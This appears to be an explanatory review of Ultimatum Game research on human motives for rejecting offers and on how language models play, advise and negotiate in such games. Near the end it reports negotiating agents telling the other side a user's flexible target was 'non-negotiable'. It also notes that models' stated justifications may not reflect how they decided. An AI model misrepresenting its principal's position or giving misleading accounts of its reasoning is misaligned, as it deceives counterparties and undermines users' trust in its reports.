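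Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe summarise their main result as spite being necessary and sufficient for rejecting a positive offer. This is less damaging to the fairness reading than it sounds, because they use "spite" for any positive α. They state that in their setting this is equivalent to an aversion to being behind, which is one of the two parts of Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. The result also holds only for the preferences they assume, which leave out reciprocity.

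Numerical support for the model is thin. Estimated from 96 participants in another experiment, it predicted an average rejection threshold of about 3% of the sum, against 33% in the Spanish data. The paper attributes part of the difference to the games used for the estimates, in which 81% of participants accepted a split as unequal as 85–15, and treats the exercise as qualitative. The exercise did identify two types of people who reject offers, one giving nearly 40% as dictator and the other giving nothing.

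### Anger without another outlet

In the standard game, refusing is the only way a responder can tell the proposer anything. Xiao and Houser's 2005 paper *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior* tested whether people would refuse less if they could complain for free. Sixty-two pairs of students played the standard game for $20, and 86 pairs played a version in which the responder could send the proposer a written note with the decision. The proposer had already made the offer and the pair would not play again, so the note could not win the responder a better deal.

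Responders refused 12 of 20 offers of $4 or less (60%) when they could not write notes, and 6 of 19 (32%) when they could. Most of those who could write notes wrote something angry, including several who took the money. One accepted $4 and wrote, "Thanks For Nothing." The samples are small, and the difference is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.04), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

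If the effect is real, many responders were giving up money to express disapproval and stopped when they could express it more cheaply in a note. Xiao and Houser suggest that writing the note may bring relief or be a satisfying punishment in itself. They also suggest that it may let the responder take the money without seeming to accept an inferior position. That would make this experiment evidence for pride as much as for anger.

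Buskens's team argue against anger as the cause. Their responders reported more anger about unfair offers in the impunity game than in the Ultimatum Game, yet rejected far fewer of them. The team also measured tiny movements of the frowning muscles and found that unfair offers made people frown, but frowning did not predict rejection.

Anger as a cause of rejection does not rule out fairness, though. In their notes, responders complain of greed and point out that the proposer could have chosen an equal split. People who had no view about fairness would have had little to be angry about. The experiment casts doubt on a narrower claim, that responders refuse because they want a fairer distribution, because a responder who writes a note and takes $4 leaves the distribution as unequal as the proposer made it.

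### Habits from repeated dealings

Outside the laboratory, people usually bargain with someone they will meet again, or whose friends will hear about it. Refusing a bad offer then leads to better offers later. A person who has learned this may keep refusing in a laboratory experiment where it doesn't. Guala, in *Reciprocity*, contrasts explanations based on the benefits of long-term cooperation with "strong reciprocity", the theory that people will accept a loss to punish others even in a single encounter.

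John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed in 1995 how such behaviour could survive even among players who learn only from their earnings. In a simplified game, proposers can offer only $5 or $2 out of $10, and a fraction *r* of responders refuse $2. Offering $2 earns the proposer $8(1 − *r*) on average, while offering $5 always earns $5. If *r* is above 37.5%, proposers earn more by offering $5 and gradually learn to do so.

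If only one proposer in a hundred offers $2, responders who would refuse it lose an average of two cents a game, so they have little reason to learn to accept. A proposer who makes a low offer when half of responders refuse loses a dollar on average. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson therefore argued that responders' behaviour should contain more random variation than proposers', and that learning with this kind of noise readily settles on Nash equilibria in which responders would refuse low offers, even though nobody in the model cares about fairness.

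Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, reviewed this evolutionary model and a later one and found that their results come mainly from bias in the mutations, or random changes of strategy. If a responder who changes strategy at random is as likely to demand $9 as $1, random changes will raise demands in a population that starts near zero. Much of what looks like a taste for fairness would then come from an assumption about how strategies mutate.

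A related theory reinterprets the strongest evidence for blame. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that people refuse an 8–2 split more often when the proposer could have offered 5–5 than when the only alternative was 2–8. Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan (2023), in *Ultimatum game*, explain this without assuming that responders care about intentions. In their model, a responder refuses when the proposer will regret the lost deal more than the responder does, since only then could refusing push the proposer towards a better offer. A responder can hope to force an equal split but not a 2–8 one. Their theory predicts more refusals when the responder is richer than the proposer, because losing the money hurts the responder less, whereas a concern for fairness gives no reason to refuse more. Aleksanyan and colleagues propose testing this in an experiment.

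Their account, like the habit account, has to explain why people try to teach a lesson to a stranger they won't meet again. Experience in the laboratory doesn't clearly stop them from doing so. In the first experiment, responders rejected more offers when they came back a week later, though they also received lower ones. A learned habit could also vary with the situation, since people learn in everyday life to resent a deliberate slight more than bad luck. Such a habit would produce much of the sensitivity to experimental treatments that supports the fairness reading.

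### Local norms

If people bring their everyday habits to the game, their play should vary with how they live. Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested this in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and slash-and-burn farmers, and published the full results in 2005. Average offers ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders rejected only one of 21 offers, although American students would have rejected many more offers this low.

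In the same project, the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers above half about as readily as low ones. A large gift there creates a social debt that puts the receiver in a subordinate position. *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* cites several experiments outside student populations in which responders also refused more than half. Henrich's team found that play often resembled everyday dealings, and that offers were higher where people traded more in markets and gained more from working together. Individual traits such as age, sex and wealth explained little.

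Defenders of the fairness reading can point out that the self-interested prediction failed in all fifteen societies, and can argue that people everywhere dislike unfair treatment but differ about what counts as unfair. However, Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that no proposer will offer more than half, and the average offer in Lamalera was above half. A looser theory, in which each society has its own standard of fairness, fits the data better but predicts much less.

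### The dispute over the Fehr–Schmidt numbers

Binmore, who helped develop the learning model, favours an explanation based on social norms. He and Avner Shaked suggest that people enter the laboratory with a variety of norms and that the way the experimenter presents the game triggers one of them. If the resulting behaviour is close to a Nash equilibrium, it persists, as in the Ultimatum Game. If it isn't, players drift away from it as they gain experience. Binmore and Shaked note that in the prisoner's dilemma, the share of players who refuse to cooperate rises from somewhat under half among beginners to around 90% after about ten trials.

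Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, object that nobody has listed the norms or explained how the way a game is presented determines which one applies. Nearly any split can be a Nash equilibrium of the Ultimatum Game, so a theorist can explain any result afterwards by naming a suitable norm. Evidence can contradict their own model, which they count as an advantage.

*On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (Shaked, 2006) argues that adjusting the model's parameters keeps it from failing. Fehr and Schmidt used Ultimatum Game results to assign values of α and β to a population, then used those values to explain other games. Shaked argues that the results cannot determine the values. About 40% of proposers offered half, which shows only that their β is at least 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt set it at 0.6. Any other value from 0.5 up to 1 would have fitted the Ultimatum Game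 equally well, but two of the later games required a value of at least 0.6 and below about 0.83.

The results also did not show how the same person behaved in both roles, so they could not establish whether people with a high α also have a high β. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that they do, and one of their explanations depended on this assumption. The Spanish experiments later provided such data, and people who refuse every unequal offer but give nothing as dictators don't fit the assumption.

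Fehr and Schmidt used different numbers again in later papers on contracts. Applying the threshold α/(1 + 2α) to both sets shows how much the change matters.

| Population | Share of people | α | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 paper | 30% | 0 | any |
| | 30% | 0.5 | 25% |
| | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| | 10% | 4 | 44% |
| Contract papers | 60% | 0 | any |
| | 40% | 2 | 40% |

In the first population, 70% of responders would refuse an offer of a fifth of the sum, compared with 40% in the second. Actual responders refuse such offers about half the time.

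Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the literature on inequity aversion as a case study of why experimenters should be more rigorous. Fehr and Schmidt answer that they never claimed to have found the only possible distribution of types, and that they had described their exercise as a first and "rather crude" test. They simplified the numbers for the contract papers because solving those games with four types of people would have been very tedious, and they used the same simplified set in all three. Some of their results, such as the extreme outcome when proposers compete, hold whatever the distribution. Catherine Eckel and Herbert Gintis sided with Fehr and Schmidt. In *Blaming the Messenger* (2009) they call the critique deeply flawed, and in their published reply (2010) they cite a considerable body of other experiments in support of inequity aversion. Binmore and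 Shaked responded that neither reply had challenged any of their facts.

Fehr and Schmidt's answer reasonably defends a simple model that organises results from many games. But they also accept that reciprocity and other motives operate alongside inequity aversion, which is the most important concession for interpreting a rejection. Ultimatum Game results are also compatible with many distributions of α and β, and Fehr and Schmidt consider it a research priority to describe the different types of people better.

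### What a model inherits by matching people

A language model that rejects low offers as often as people do has matched a rate that combines people with different motives. Of every 100 adults in the Spanish city, about 45 refused every offer below half. Roughly 32 of these had split the money equally in the Dictator Game, 8 had given nothing, and the rest had given something in between. A model that refused such offers in 45 of 100 runs would match the overall rate. But if it also gave nothing in every run of the Dictator Game, it would most closely resemble the 8 spiteful people, not the sample as a whole.

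Even if a model rejected offers for the same reasons people do, its rejections would be evidence of an unknown mix of fairness, pride, spite, anger and habit. The choice of human benchmark also matters, since a model that rejected offers of a fifth of the sum half the time would be typical of American students but very unusual among the Machiguenga.

Accepting a low offer is ambiguous too. In the 2017 study, 61 people paid to punish dictators who had been unfair to strangers but accepted every unfair offer made to themselves. In the other games, they were at least as generous and cooperative as the people who both punished dictators and rejected unfair offers. A model that accepts every low offer might therefore resemble some of the most fair-minded people in the experiment more than a model that rejects low offers does.

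## The view that models imitate what people do and write

A person who refuses a $2 offer has some motive, whether fairness, pride or spite. On the imitation view, a language model needs no such motive. It outputs "reject" because its developers trained it to predict how human writing continues, and in human writing people often turn down stingy offers.

The best argument for this view is its simplicity. The first and longest stage of training rewards a model only for imitation, so everyone has to accept that models imitate. Researchers who believe that models also have a fairness preference need to find behaviour that imitation doesn't already explain, and a human-like rejection rate doesn't qualify. Even the finer adjustments in human play that suggest a concern for fairness may not be enough. People resent a deliberate slight more than bad luck, and they have written about this for centuries,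 in novels and court judgments as well as in economics journals. A model that had learned from those texts might well refuse an 8–2 split more often when the proposer had passed over 5–5, without any concern for how people are treated.

The same flexibility makes the view hard to refute, since it can explain any result in which a model behaves like a person. Researchers can test it only if they distinguish between recall, norm imitation and role-play, because each should cause different mistakes.

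### What each kind of imitation predicts

Recall of published results should work best on the standard game. Suppose the experimenter instead pays the responder $5 for rejecting. A responder who wants money should now refuse an offer of $4 out of $10. A model that repeats the literature will accept it, because people in published experiments nearly always accept 40%. Recall should also fail when the prompt disguises the game so that it no longer resembles a published experiment.

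Norm imitation draws on everyday behaviour and talk, so it should still work when the game is disguised. A model trained on thousands of quarrels over rent and inheritances can apply what it learned to an unpublished game. It is more likely to go wrong where people's behaviour differs from what they say, because training data presumably contains much more talk about sharing than records of people sharing. For example, most people would call an equal split fair, but the average offer in the Ultimatum Game is about 40%.

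When a model role-plays, it chooses as the character described or implied by the prompt would. Changing the description should therefore change the model's choices a great deal, even if the payoffs stay the same. Without a description, the model may still be role-playing, because post-training gives it the default role of a helpful assistant, which one might expect to be generous and slow to take offence.

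| | Choices should change when | Choices should stay the same when |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | the rules or setting no longer match published experiments | the players get new names |
| Norm imitation | the setting calls for a different custom | a familiar kind of dispute appears in a new game |
| Role-play | the prompt describes a different character | the same character gets the same offer in other words |

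A model can also combine them, for instance by playing an altruist on the basis of how people usually describe altruists.

### Acceptance rates for imaginary people

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) obtained a human-like acceptance curve by having a model complete a short scenario rather than asking it what it would do. In one example, Mr. Wagner receives $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. The text ends with "Ms. Huang decides to", and they recorded the probabilities that the model gave to "accept" and "reject". They repeated this for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and for 10,000 pairs of names, built from 500 surnames and the titles Mr. and Ms.

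The work dates from 2022, and its largest model for this game was OpenAI's text-davinci-002. That model almost always predicted acceptance for offers of half the money or more and rarely for offers of $0 or $1, in close agreement with human results. The smaller models predicted about the same acceptance rate whatever the offer.

The large model's predictions also varied with the names. It predicted that men would accept $2 from a woman 60% of the time, but that women would accept $2 from a man only 20% of the time. A pair of names with a high acceptance rate at one low offer also had a high rate at the others, so the variation was not random noise. Aher and colleagues connect the result to a "chivalry hypothesis" about men bargaining with women, though they note that experiments with people don't consistently find such gender differences.

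If the model had only been repeating the published acceptance curve, it should have produced the same curve for every pair of names. The gap between men and women looks more like norm imitation and role-play, in which the model forecasts what a certain sort of person would do. Recall could still account for the overall shape of the curve. Aher and colleagues accept that the training data almost certainly described the experiments they were replicating. They wrote new material for their three other studies to get around this, but not for the Ultimatum Game. (Researchers have since developed more direct tests for contamination.)

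The 2022 result therefore shows that a program can reproduce the human acceptance curve while predicting someone else's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about present-day assistants, because post-training can change what a model imitates. Aher and colleagues found an example when they asked imaginary people general-knowledge questions, such as the melting point of aluminium. In later models, most of these people gave exactly the right answer, which real people don't do.

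### Fair and selfish instructions

Once chat models became available, researchers could tell a model what kind of player to be. Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had two copies of GPT-4 divide $100 in each of five rounds. The prompt asked each copy to pretend to be a human who maximises payoffs, thinks strategically and has either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". Selfish proposers offered about $30 on average and fair proposers about $40, which is close to the human average. Against selfish proposers, fair responders rejected 17.8% of offers and selfish responders rejected 5%.

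Replacing one phrase was enough to move GPT-4 from ungenerous play to roughly average human play. But not all of the rejections expressed the assigned concern for fairness. They were most common in the third round because, by GPT-4's account, many responders had accepted two falling offers in the hope of a better one, then rejected the third to push the proposer into raising the next. That would make sense for a selfish player too, since Guo's players met the same opponent five times.

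Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, asked GPT-4 to impersonate either "a human called Jerry" or a Jerry "who cares a lot about fairness", and collected ten answers for each possible offer out of $10. They used the answers to train a small program to play as responder against a proposer that learned by trial and error. The proposer settled on keeping $8 against the ordinary Jerry and on an equal split against the fair-minded one. The ordinary Jerry accepted offers more readily than most people, who refuse an offer of a fifth of the sum about half the time.

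GPT-4's offers varied less than people's when it was given no character to play. Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-Like Decision Making*, ran 1,000 proposers at each of several temperatures, and nearly all of them offered exactly half. Half is also the most common human offer, but many people offer something else. The result fits imitation of what people say is fair better than imitation of what they do.

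Kitadai and colleagues then added ten human decisions to the prompt, each with a reason they had written for it, and asked GPT-4 to answer in the same way. At most temperatures the most common offer fell to 40%. They conclude that better reasoning moves the model towards the self-interested solution, but 40% is still far from the smallest possible offer. The model could also have been copying the examples, so this experiment can't separate reasoning from imitation.

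### Seventeen models and five degrees of selfishness

Those studies each used one or two models. *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It also replaced the improvised characters with a scale from psychology, the Dark Factor of Personality, which measures how far people pursue their own interests at others' expense. Psychologists consider this tendency the common core of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy.

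Each prompt assigned and described one of five levels. At level 1, the model represented someone who puts fairness and cooperation above personal gain. At level 5, it represented someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests and may enjoy other people's suffering. Proposers had €40 and chose between an equal split and keeping €32. Responders always faced the €8 offer. Every model played each role 1,000 times at each level and at two temperatures. Including further runs that assigned no personality, the models made more than 400,000 decisions.

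| Assigned selfishness | Proposers offering half | Responders accepting €8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 (highest) | 17% | 75% |

The proposers followed their descriptions closely. All 17 models made fewer fair offers as the assigned selfishness rose, and changing the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 made almost no difference. The responders showed no such trend. (Ferraz and colleagues summarise their acceptance rates as 75–92%, which leaves out the 69% at level 1.)

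The responder averages also combine models that behaved very differently. Five models accepted every offer, while an "uncensored" version of Llama 2 accepted only about 20%. In the journal version, *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, February 2026), the researchers calculate that the assigned personality directly explains 37% of the variation in proposers' choices but only 4% in responders' choices, while the choice of model explains 42% in responders' choices. A published rejection rate from one of these models would therefore depend mainly on which model the researcher had picked.

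In 2025, Ferraz and colleagues interpreted the results as "prompt-driven regularities rather than genuine motivational processes". This is hard to dispute for the proposers, who were instructed to answer in keeping with their assigned traits. Their prompt also contained a sample answer in which a low score on the scale leads to the 50:50 split. The responders' prompt contained no sample answer, which may explain part of the difference between the two roles.

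Ferraz and colleagues attribute the difference to how clear the payoffs are. A proposer has to guess what the responder will accept, so personality can affect the offer, whereas a responder chooses between €8 and nothing. But people's responses to the same choice varied greatly with personality, so clear payoffs can't be the whole explanation.

### What selfish people actually do

The human comparison group consisted of 4,166 visitors to a website that offers a free test of the same trait. They played for imaginary money, as the models did. Ferraz and colleagues write in their introduction that selfish people in this group accepted unfair offers more readily, but in their results they write that selfish people rejected them more often.

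The data support the second description. Each one-standard-deviation increase in selfishness score cut the odds of accepting by 60%. Acceptance fell by 76 percentage points from the lowest of five selfishness levels to the highest, so at most 24% of the most selfish people took the €8. The psychologists who ran the human experiment had expected this, because the trait includes a willingness to hurt others as well as greed. This result is another reason not to treat a refusal as a sign of fairness.

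Two very different patterns happened to produce nearly the same average acceptance rate, 80.0% for models and 81.0% for people. The models' average gives equal weight to five invented personalities and doesn't reflect a trend like the one in the human data.

The correction also changes how to interpret another test in the journal version. Ferraz and colleagues wrote stronger descriptions for five of the models, spelling out what each personality implied for the game. They told the fairest responders that leaving greed unpunished encourages exploitation, and the most selfish that rejecting money is irrational. With these descriptions, the correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46, compared with −0.31 among people.

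The stronger descriptions thus made the models less like real people. Real selfish responders often reject offers out of hostility, but the prompt described selfish people as calculating, and the models played them that way, as we would expect if they were role-playing. When researchers describe a character in detail, their data may therefore reflect their own theory of that character.

The models' stated reasons followed the assigned personality even when their choices didn't. From level 1 to level 5, the share of justifications containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%, and the share containing "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. These trends appeared in both roles. The prompt asked for a decision first and then a justification based on the assigned traits, so the justifications are weak evidence of how the models decided. A model that rejects €8 and writes about fairness may only be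 giving the explanation that the prompt requested.

A smaller test covered two of OpenAI's proprietary models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, with 200 decisions per model in each role. As proposers, both models always offered half at levels 1 and 2 and never did from level 3 upwards. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every offer at every level. The two models were more capable than the open ones but behaved less like people.

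### Matching a population with numbered traits

Models can come much closer to human results if researchers combine several characters. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 short profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and had it play ten roles from economic games, including both roles in the Ultimatum Game. They compared its choices with 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people, mostly students in classrooms.

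With no profile, GPT-4.1 generally kept choosing the same one or two options, as the GPT-4 proposers in Kitadai's study had done. Jackson and colleagues then mixed the profiles in whatever proportions best reproduced the human choices. With three traits, the mixtures largely overlapped with the human distributions in most games. Fairness was the most useful single trait for responders in the Ultimatum Game.

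Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not by itself establish people's motives, so it does not show that people reject offers because of fairness. Nor does it show that GPT-4.1 understands fairness as people do. The researchers also tried irrelevant traits, such as how much milk somebody takes in coffee. When they matched individual people, even one irrelevant trait improved the fit, because any variation in the prompt produces some variation in the choices and so gives the procedure more to select from. The economic traits fitted better, but part of their success comes from this flexibility.

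Newer models respond to such profiles in much the same way. Jackson and colleagues repeated the single-trait tests on four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and the traits' effects across the ten roles closely resembled those in GPT-4.1.

None of these experiments settles whether a model has a preference of its own, because a model that prefers fairness could still play a selfish character on request. The runs without a personality in the 17-model study might have shown how the models behave without an assigned character, but the prompt for those runs told them to consider only payoffs and the chance of acceptance, and not to introduce values.

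### Whether a learned preference is still a preference

Someone who thinks models can care about fairness may accept most of this evidence and reply that people learn fairness by imitation too. Average offers differed widely across the small-scale societies Henrich studied, in line with how people traded and worked together. Unless these differences are inborn, people must have learned their standards from those around them, but that doesn't mean a whale hunter in Lamalera only appears to care about sharing.

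The reply succeeds as an objection to arguing from origins, because a fairness preference is defined as a stable disposition to pay for fairness, regardless of how it was acquired. A model could acquire one by imitating norms, much as a child does through upbringing. The reply is less effective against explanations based on recall and role-play. A model that refuses $2 only when it recognises the game has no general disposition, and one that refuses only when prompted to play fair-minded Jerry has the disposition only while that prompt is in place.

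However, the reply doesn't show that any model has adopted the norms it learned. Someone can know a norm without holding it. A selfish proposer who offers 40% because responders would refuse less knows what other people consider fair but has no wish to be fair to them. Training on text rewards this sort of knowledge, since the model's task is to predict what people will write. Ferraz and colleagues leave open whether their results reflect dispositions or associations between words in the training data.

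A held norm should differ from a performed one in stability as well as origin. It should survive changes unrelated to fairness, including neutral rewording. One such change, swapping the titles "Mr." and "Ms." between the two players, could triple the acceptance rate for a $2 offer in Aher's experiment. But the model was predicting other people's choices, so the result doesn't show that its own preference was unstable. Stability alone also doesn't show that a model holds a fairness norm. GPT-5.1 was perfectly stable when it accepted €8 at every level of selfishness, but always accepting shows no willingness to pay for fairness.

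Someone who holds a norm should also follow it in other games. In the Spanish city, most of the people who refused every unequal offer also gave half in the Dictator Game. But a model playing an assigned character can also be consistent across games. Jackson and colleagues chose the profile that best matched a person's decisions in several games, then had GPT-4.1 use it to predict the same person's choice in another. On average, its errors were only about 11% larger than those of a statistical model trained on other people's choices in that game. If an assigned character carries over this well, consistency across games is evidence of a preference only when the prompt has not supplied the character.

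A real loss is harder to imitate than a refusal, but the models in these experiments lost nothing by refusing, because the euros and dollars were imaginary. The website visitors also lost nothing, so their refusals are weaker evidence than those of Cameron's Indonesian students, who gave up real money.

A researcher could give a refusal consequences by making the prize something the model needs for a task. Suppose two models have to divide ten web searches, and each is trying to answer a difficult question for its user. A responder that refuses two searches because the other model would keep eight has to answer without any. If it repeatedly refused such offers, with no assigned character and no mention of a known game, recall and role-play would be poor explanations. It might still have learned to refuse by imitating norms, but that would not count against its having a preference.

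## The view that models are serving other ends

A person who offers half may care about fairness or may only want the offer accepted, and the same doubt applies to a model. It could offer half because half is safe, because post-training made it accommodating, or because it is trying to earn money for its principal, the person or firm it negotiates for. On this view, the model's choices follow from an aim set by its training or prompt, and need not express fairness or copy what people do.

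The view explains offers more easily than rejections. In a single round, a model that aims to reach a deal accepts any offer. So does a model that aims to make money for its principal, because even $2 is more than nothing. An agreeable model has no reason to refuse either. A refusal fits the view only if it brings some benefit beyond that round, or if the principal would want it.

### Six models and four sums of money

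In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested how models play when nobody assigns them a character. They varied the sum ($10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000), whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether its opponent was a person or another AI, which gave 16 combinations in each role. They ran each combination 50 times (100 times in the early runs), starting a new conversation each time. As responder, the model stated a minimum acceptable offer instead of accepting or rejecting a particular offer.

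None of the six models was at the frontier even in January 2026. Five ran on an ordinary laptop, and the sixth, GPT-5 mini, is one of OpenAI's smaller models.

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (32 billion) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
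| Mistral (7 billion) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini comes close to the selfish prediction in both roles. Mistral and Llama 3.2 give away more than half. A dislike of inequality can't explain this, because a proposer who offers 68% leaves the other player 36 percentage points ahead. Araujo and Uhlig call this behaviour the "altruistic mode".

Offers varied widely around these averages. According to the paper's regression estimates, DeepSeek offered human responders close to half at every sum, whether it played for itself or advised a person. When it advised a person who faced an AI, it offered about 10%. When it played for itself against an AI, it offered 54% of $10 but only 6% of $10,000. Human proposers hardly change their offers as the stakes rise. Llama 3.3 was even more erratic. With $10 to split with another AI, it offered about 92% when playing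 for itself and about 20% when advising a person.

A fairness preference has to hold across situations that raise the same issue. DeepSeek offers another AI half of $10 but a sixteenth of $10,000. The view that an AI has no claim to an equal share could justify treating people and AIs differently, but it would not explain why the share offered to an AI changes with the amount.

### Fairness as a way to get a deal accepted

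Each answer had to begin with a rationale. In most rationales for generous offers, rejection is the main risk and giving up money is the way to avoid it. Where fairness comes up, it is usually as a way to make acceptance more likely. Mistral, advising a person who faced an AI, suggested keeping $1 and giving away $9 to make a deal likely while "not leaving myself completely destitute". Many models kept mentioning fairness while their offers moved away from an equal split as the sum or the opponent changed.

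Suppose a proposer wants only money and knows nothing about the responder, whose minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the whole sum. An offer of share *s* is then accepted with probability *s*, so the proposer earns (1 − *s*)*s* of the sum on average, which is highest when *s* is one half. Caution therefore doesn't justify offering more than half, even when the proposer is completely ignorant of the responder's minimum.

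If the proposer also values the deal itself, by an amount *k* expressed as a fraction of the sum, the average benefit becomes *s*(1 − *s* + *k*) and the best offer is (1 + *k*)/2. Llama 3.2's offer of 68% would then mean that reaching agreement is worth about 36% of the sum to the model, on top of its own share. Nobody has measured *k* in a model, but one would expect it to be positive if training had rewarded agreement for its own sake.

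Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training on human ratings may lead a model to concede too early or to settle near an equal split, because people tend to favour agreeable replies. They offer this as a possible explanation, separate from poor reasoning. Araujo and Uhlig also suspect this kind of training, though they did not compare models before and after it.

Araujo and Uhlig warn that a rationale does not reliably show that optimisation produced the offer. The abstract of the revised version, *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), states more bluntly that altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". The earlier caution seems right, because a model can produce a plausible argument for an offer it would have made anyway. Still, the rationale came before the offer and could have influenced it, which makes it better evidence than a justification written afterwards.

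The same caution weakens another of their conclusions. They use the rationales to argue that recall of published experiments plays little or no part. Yet a fair number of the rationales contain textbook vocabulary such as "Nash equilibrium" and "tit-for-tat", some of it misapplied. (They list among the mistakes the claim that an altruistic split is a Nash equilibrium. That claim is defensible, since nearly any split can be one if the responder would refuse less.)

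Acceptance-seeking also fails to explain some offers. When Gemma advised a person who faced another person, it recommended offering only a few per cent of the sum, and GPT-5 mini recommended about 3.5%. Human responders nearly always refuse such offers. Other studies give the acceptance-seeking explanation mixed support. Only five of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested offered more in the Ultimatum Game than in the Dictator Game, where nobody can refuse. Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) report in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* that advice on sharing from GPT-3.5, an older model, did not respond to strategic risk.

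### How much money the proposers gave up

If these models were trying to earn money, they did it badly. Araujo and Uhlig assume that a human responder accepts any offer of 25% or more, so the most a proposer can earn from $10 is $7.50. A proposer who offers $5 gives up a third of that, and one who offers $1 earns nothing because the responder refuses. For AI responders, Araujo and Uhlig use the same model's average minimum acceptable offer as the threshold.

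By this measure, Llama 3.3 was so generous when it played for itself that it gave up about 96% of the attainable money. Gemma gave up all of it by being too stingy when it advised one person against another. The measure also counts an offer that falls just short as a total loss. GPT-5 mini lost 96% when it advised a person against an AI, apparently because many of its offers fell slightly short. Those offers averaged just under 1%, and its own minimum averaged 0.8%.

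Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models do not maximise expected payoff. The models' results do fall short of the maximum, but a model can try to maximise payoff and fail. GPT-5 mini's advice to offer a person 3.5% is the textbook solution, and a model could give it while trying to make its user money but misjudging how people respond. Payoffs alone can't show whether a model has another aim or is bad at earning.

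### "Should I" and "would you"

The comparison between playing for oneself and advising a person is flawed because the prompts also differed in wording. When the proposer was a person, the prompt began "I need your help with an economic problem" and the question was how much "should I propose". When the proposer was an AI, the prompt left out the request for help and the question was how much "do you propose". For responders, the question was the lowest share "that I should accept" if the responder was a person and "that you would accept" if it was an AI.

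Changing the player therefore also changed the question from a prediction or decision to a request for advice. The words "economic problem" may also have cued the textbook answer. Llama 3.3's fall from 92% to 20% might reflect a tendency to favor its user, the words "economic problem", or the difference between "should" and "do". A cleaner experiment would have asked every model the same question and changed only who received the money.

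A replication on consumer products, *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026), found much less extreme play by ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. All five made average offers of between 30% and 47% and gave up between 25% and 63% of the feasible payoff. They offered 4 to 25 percentage points more to a human responder than to an AI. When acting as responder for a person, they also raised the minimum offer they would accept by 11 to 26 points.

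The higher minimum doesn't fit well with the idea that a model simply earns money for its principal, because in a single round it can only lose deals for the principal. Gu argues that the pattern doesn't fit a simple principal–agent account and that training has led the models to behave as if they were human. A more modest explanation is that the models advise a person to do what people usually do, or to insist on what people usually think they deserve. If Gu kept the original wording, the difference between "should" and "would" could also explain some of the gap.

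### Bargaining for a principal

Businesses that deploy negotiating agents care whether the agents advance their interests, which is a different standard from human play. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies contracts between firms, treats this as the central question, rather than whether agents bargain like humans. It therefore compares agents with a theoretical equilibrium and counts accepting a deal worse than no deal as an error. By that standard, refusing a profitable but unequal offer is also an error, unless it leads to a better one.

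Present models are often too accommodating to meet the standard. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents could bargain over several features of a deal at once. They accurately inferred what the other side valued, then conceded it without reliably getting anything valuable in return. Agents with more information often made worse trades, and sellers conceded more than buyers. Such an agent might well propose an equal split, and an observer might mistake its weakness for fairness.

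The principal's requests can change the outcome considerably. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations in seven games with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. One game was a version of the Ultimatum Game in which the two sides took turns proposing how to split $100. In one condition, each agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In another, one side's agent had no description and had to ask its user instead. GPT-5.6 Terra played this user, who also had to approve the final deal.

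In the Ultimatum Game, the side with a user earned 25.9% more by the study's measure, and all eight models gained. But when the user replied only with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the average gain across the seven games disappeared. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent, the gain was about 21% when another copy of Terra played the user and about 5% when Claude Sonnet 5 did. A model with a firm standard of its own for dividing $100 should not have shifted so readily with its user's guidance.

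Pan and colleagues also observed agents treating flexible wishes as fixed limits, in 2.9% of runs without a user and 17.4% of runs with one. In one case the user had described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". The tactic barely helped. It does make refusals harder to interpret, because an agent can present a bargaining position as a matter of principle.

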